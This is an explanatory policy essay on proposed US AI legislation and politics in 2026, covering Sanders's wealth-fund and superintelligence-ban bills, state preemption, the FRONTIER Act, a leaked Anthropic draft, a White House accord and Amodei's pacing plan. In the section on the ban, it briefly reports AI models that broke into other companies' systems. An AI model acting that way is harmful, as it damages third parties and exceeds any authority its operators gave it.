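Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would do the most to change who owns AI companies. Each large AI company would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its stock into a public fund, which his office values at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2026). Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party.

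The bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a tax in exact proportion to a company's outstanding equity. The tax would therefore seem to take half of every class of stock, including shares with extra votes. If Mark Zuckerberg held 60% of the votes in Meta's AI business, the tax would leave him with 30%, and he could no longer outvote everyone else.

With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block anything that needs a shareholder majority but couldn't pass anything alone. Managers, not shareholders, usually decide when to release a model, so the commissioners would have to influence such decisions through the directors they help elect. The same seven commissioners would hold half the votes at every large AI company, which might also bother someone who objects to a handful of people controlling AI.

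The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to a little over $1,000 each, as Sanders says. But checks of that size would leave little for the health care, education and housing the fund is also meant to support.

The fund would hold shares, not cash, so it would need either large dividends from the companies or buyers for some of its stock. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake after ten years would be

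50% × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30%

and the public would have lost much of its voting power.

The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including revenue from data centers and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, which is very little time for a company like Google that uses AI throughout its products.

Analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the plan would weaken American AI companies against foreign competitors. To discourage companies from leaving, the bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. But investors could back a new company in another country instead.

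The summary's "Support for this Bill" section quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund, Anthropic's for national funds with stakes in AI, and Elon Musk's for government income checks. None of the quotations supports giving the public half the stock or any votes. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January, but the bill will have to start again if it hasn't passed by then, and Trump could veto it.

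### A ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", as Sanders's office calls it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

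The bill would leave the companies with their owners but let a government agency decide what they may develop. A pause might help the leading companies at first, if they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers couldn't build competing ones.

How much the law would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. The press release describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, uses a broader definition that covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This might include models that are as good as a typical person at coding, translation and legal research, which companies already sell.

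Public opinion is closer to the pause than to the permanent ban. Most adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported a pause, but few thought AI as capable as human experts should never be developed. 40% wanted to halt its development until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

Sanders and Casar don't cite these results in their announcement. They point to AI models that had broken into other companies' systems and to earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if it became unsafe. Sanders did, however, cite Verasight's 69% figure for his stock plan.

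### Federal law against state law

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It changes which governments can make rules for AI companies, but not who owns those companies. A company that wants weaker rules would then have to persuade Congress instead of up to 50 state legislatures. A small company could also benefit, because it would have only one set of rules to learn.

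In June 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation in a Trump-backed bill, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The freeze did not become law. That December, Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI rules his administration considered too burdensome, Gizmodo reports. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so overriding them outright still requires Congress.

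The proposals became narrower in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years, though a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The same week, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state safety rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

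In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces to the broader June draft. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. One sponsor told Ripon Advance that it targets only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would give the federal government and outside auditors some power over those companies but prevent states from going further.

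A bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he praises its provisions on company security. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a court, and the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

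Anthropic had told Congress in June to leave state rules alone unless federal law was at least as strict as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law, in a statement quoted and criticized in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A draft can reasonably be incomplete, but this one's provisions on courts would still have made it harder for the government to act.

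Polls mostly show public support for letting states regulate AI. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites a November 2025 YouGov poll in which 57% opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI rules and 19% supported it. Trump voters also opposed it, 43% to 25%. Some respondents may have disliked the use of a military bill, but the Tech Oversight Project got a similar result when it asked about state powers without mentioning one. Neither question covered OpenAI's version. People who like California's rules might be happy for Congress to copy them, even if California could then no longer add to them.

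### Trump's changes of position

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Two days later Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. His adviser David Sacks said that safety was up to developers and that the fear was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

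Trump aligned himself more closely with AI companies on September 29, when six of them signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, so the companies keep their control over AI.

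Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two statements are consistent if Trump means guardrails that companies accept voluntarily. His tone changed more than his policy, although the White House has considered giving the accord legal force (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026)).

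Public opinion may have influenced the change. The midterm elections were days away, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington. But the labs' warnings and the summer's hacking incidents could also have changed Trump's mind. At the signing, Zuckerberg spoke of the need to build public confidence in AI, which is more direct evidence that the companies were thinking about the public.

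### The billionaires' own remedies

Technology billionaires have offered to share more of AI's gains, but usually not control of the companies. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, published in May 2026, collects their ideas.

| Who | Proposal | Effect on control of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | No federal income tax for the lower-earning half of Americans | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Universal high income" checks from the government | None |
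| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Universal basic compute", a share of AI's productive power for everyone | More people could use AI, but its owners would still control it |
| OpenAI | A public wealth fund, taxes on AI profits and automated labor, a four-day week | Some, if the fund had voting shares |

The checks Musk proposes don't match what most people say they want. In Blue Rose's poll, far more people wanted the government to create good jobs than to pay direct income support. A public wealth fund is more popular, at least in the form Sanders proposes, but shares without votes would give the public money and no say in how the companies are run.

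In a January essay, Amodei urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth, warning with unusual frankness that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". He was explicitly responding to public anger, but he treated the public as a threat to manage, which may not reassure people who want more say over AI. In June, Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

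As part of the companies' efforts to win people over, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million in May to help workers and communities cope with AI. Public Citizen accuses major AI companies of heavy lobbying and of setting up phony "coalitions", but doesn't name the coalitions. The companies' work on legislation is better documented. OpenAI published its June plan the same week Altman met congressional leaders, and Anthropic wrote a bill for lawmakers. A company that supplies the first draft has influence even if Congress later changes most of it. Companies can draft legislation while super PACs spend on campaigns, since politicians need both ideas and votes.

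### Amodei's November plan

On November 30, Amodei asked for much stronger government powers than Anthropic's leaked draft had offered. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. The government could also block a company from training or releasing a model, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

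Under this plan, companies would keep their stock and still decide what to build, but the government could veto dangerous projects. Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, so a company couldn't simply choose what to show them. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. He argues that voluntary steps aren't enough because only a law can bind every company.

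A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If it normally took 180 days to build each model and could do nothing useful while waiting, development would take a third to a half longer. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since staff could keep working with the older model.

The plan closely matches some polls, since large majorities in Verasight's survey wanted independent evaluators and federal power to block risky systems. But a general pause is also popular, and Amodei opposes it because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He bases his case on risk rather than public opinion.

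*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a piece in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. That description fits Washington better than the industry. The day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new step. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that week that there was no way forward without regulation.

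### Whether rules entrench the largest companies

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry, or its biggest companies, got the government to write rules that serve them. His argument is about fixed costs, which are not much lower for small companies than for large ones.

If audits and safety staff cost $20 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40%. The startup might give up or sell itself to a larger company, and the AI industry would become more concentrated. Amodei's wish for strict rules could therefore be sincere and still help Anthropic.

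Defenders of regulation answer that a law can exempt small companies. Some measures apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal site Lawfare. With that threshold, the startup in the example would pay nothing, and a company just large enough to be covered would spend 4% of its revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them from higher costs. A large customer, for example, might still require a small supplier to follow the same rules.

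A threshold based on computing power is harder to set. Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ associated with leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). If computing for a leading model cost $1 billion, a model at the cutoff would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation. Many companies can afford that, and more will as computing gets cheaper. He has a good argument against this cutoff, but it doesn't rule out a higher one.

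Exempting small companies is also risky, because a small company can make a dangerous model. Safety advocates worry especially about models that anyone can download and modify. Sacks is right that full audits would be impractical for every small custom model a business uses, but a law could require them only for models with dangerous abilities. Someone would still have to test for those abilities, so some of the expense would remain.

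The other answer to Sacks is that without rules, the largest companies decide alone. The five largest owners of AI computing power increased their share of the world total during 2024 and 2025, when there was little binding federal regulation of AI models, so regulation can't have caused much of that increase. Strict rules could still make concentration worse. Weak rules can also serve the companies. Safety advocates' main complaint about Anthropic's draft was that it would make dangerous models too hard to block, and that kind of capture would not burden startups.

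The public debate rarely separates ownership from safety. The FRONTIER Act could make every large developer safer without reducing its power. Sanders's fund could give the public half the votes, but that would not necessarily make any model safer. A poll asking whether AI companies need "more oversight" would probably find support for both approaches.

### What is law

The main binding rules in force are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about their models' risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Hashim also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that a federal bill would override. Laws like these make companies explain their decisions but mostly leave the decisions to them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) discuss important choices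 California still had to make about implementing SB 53 a year after it passed.

| Proposal | Who would gain power over AI | Closest poll result | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Seven federal commissioners | 64% support with Sanders named | Not law |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A new federal agency | 64% support a pause | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal government and auditors, while states lose power | 89% want independent evaluation, but 57% want states to keep their powers | Not law |
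| Amodei's plan | Federal government and outside evaluators | 81% would let government block a risky release | An outline, not a bill |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the companies, unless it becomes binding | 74% say government does too little to regulate AI | Signed, but voluntary |

Voters have had quicker results locally, where they can stop a data center without waiting for Congress. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in Washington eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace.
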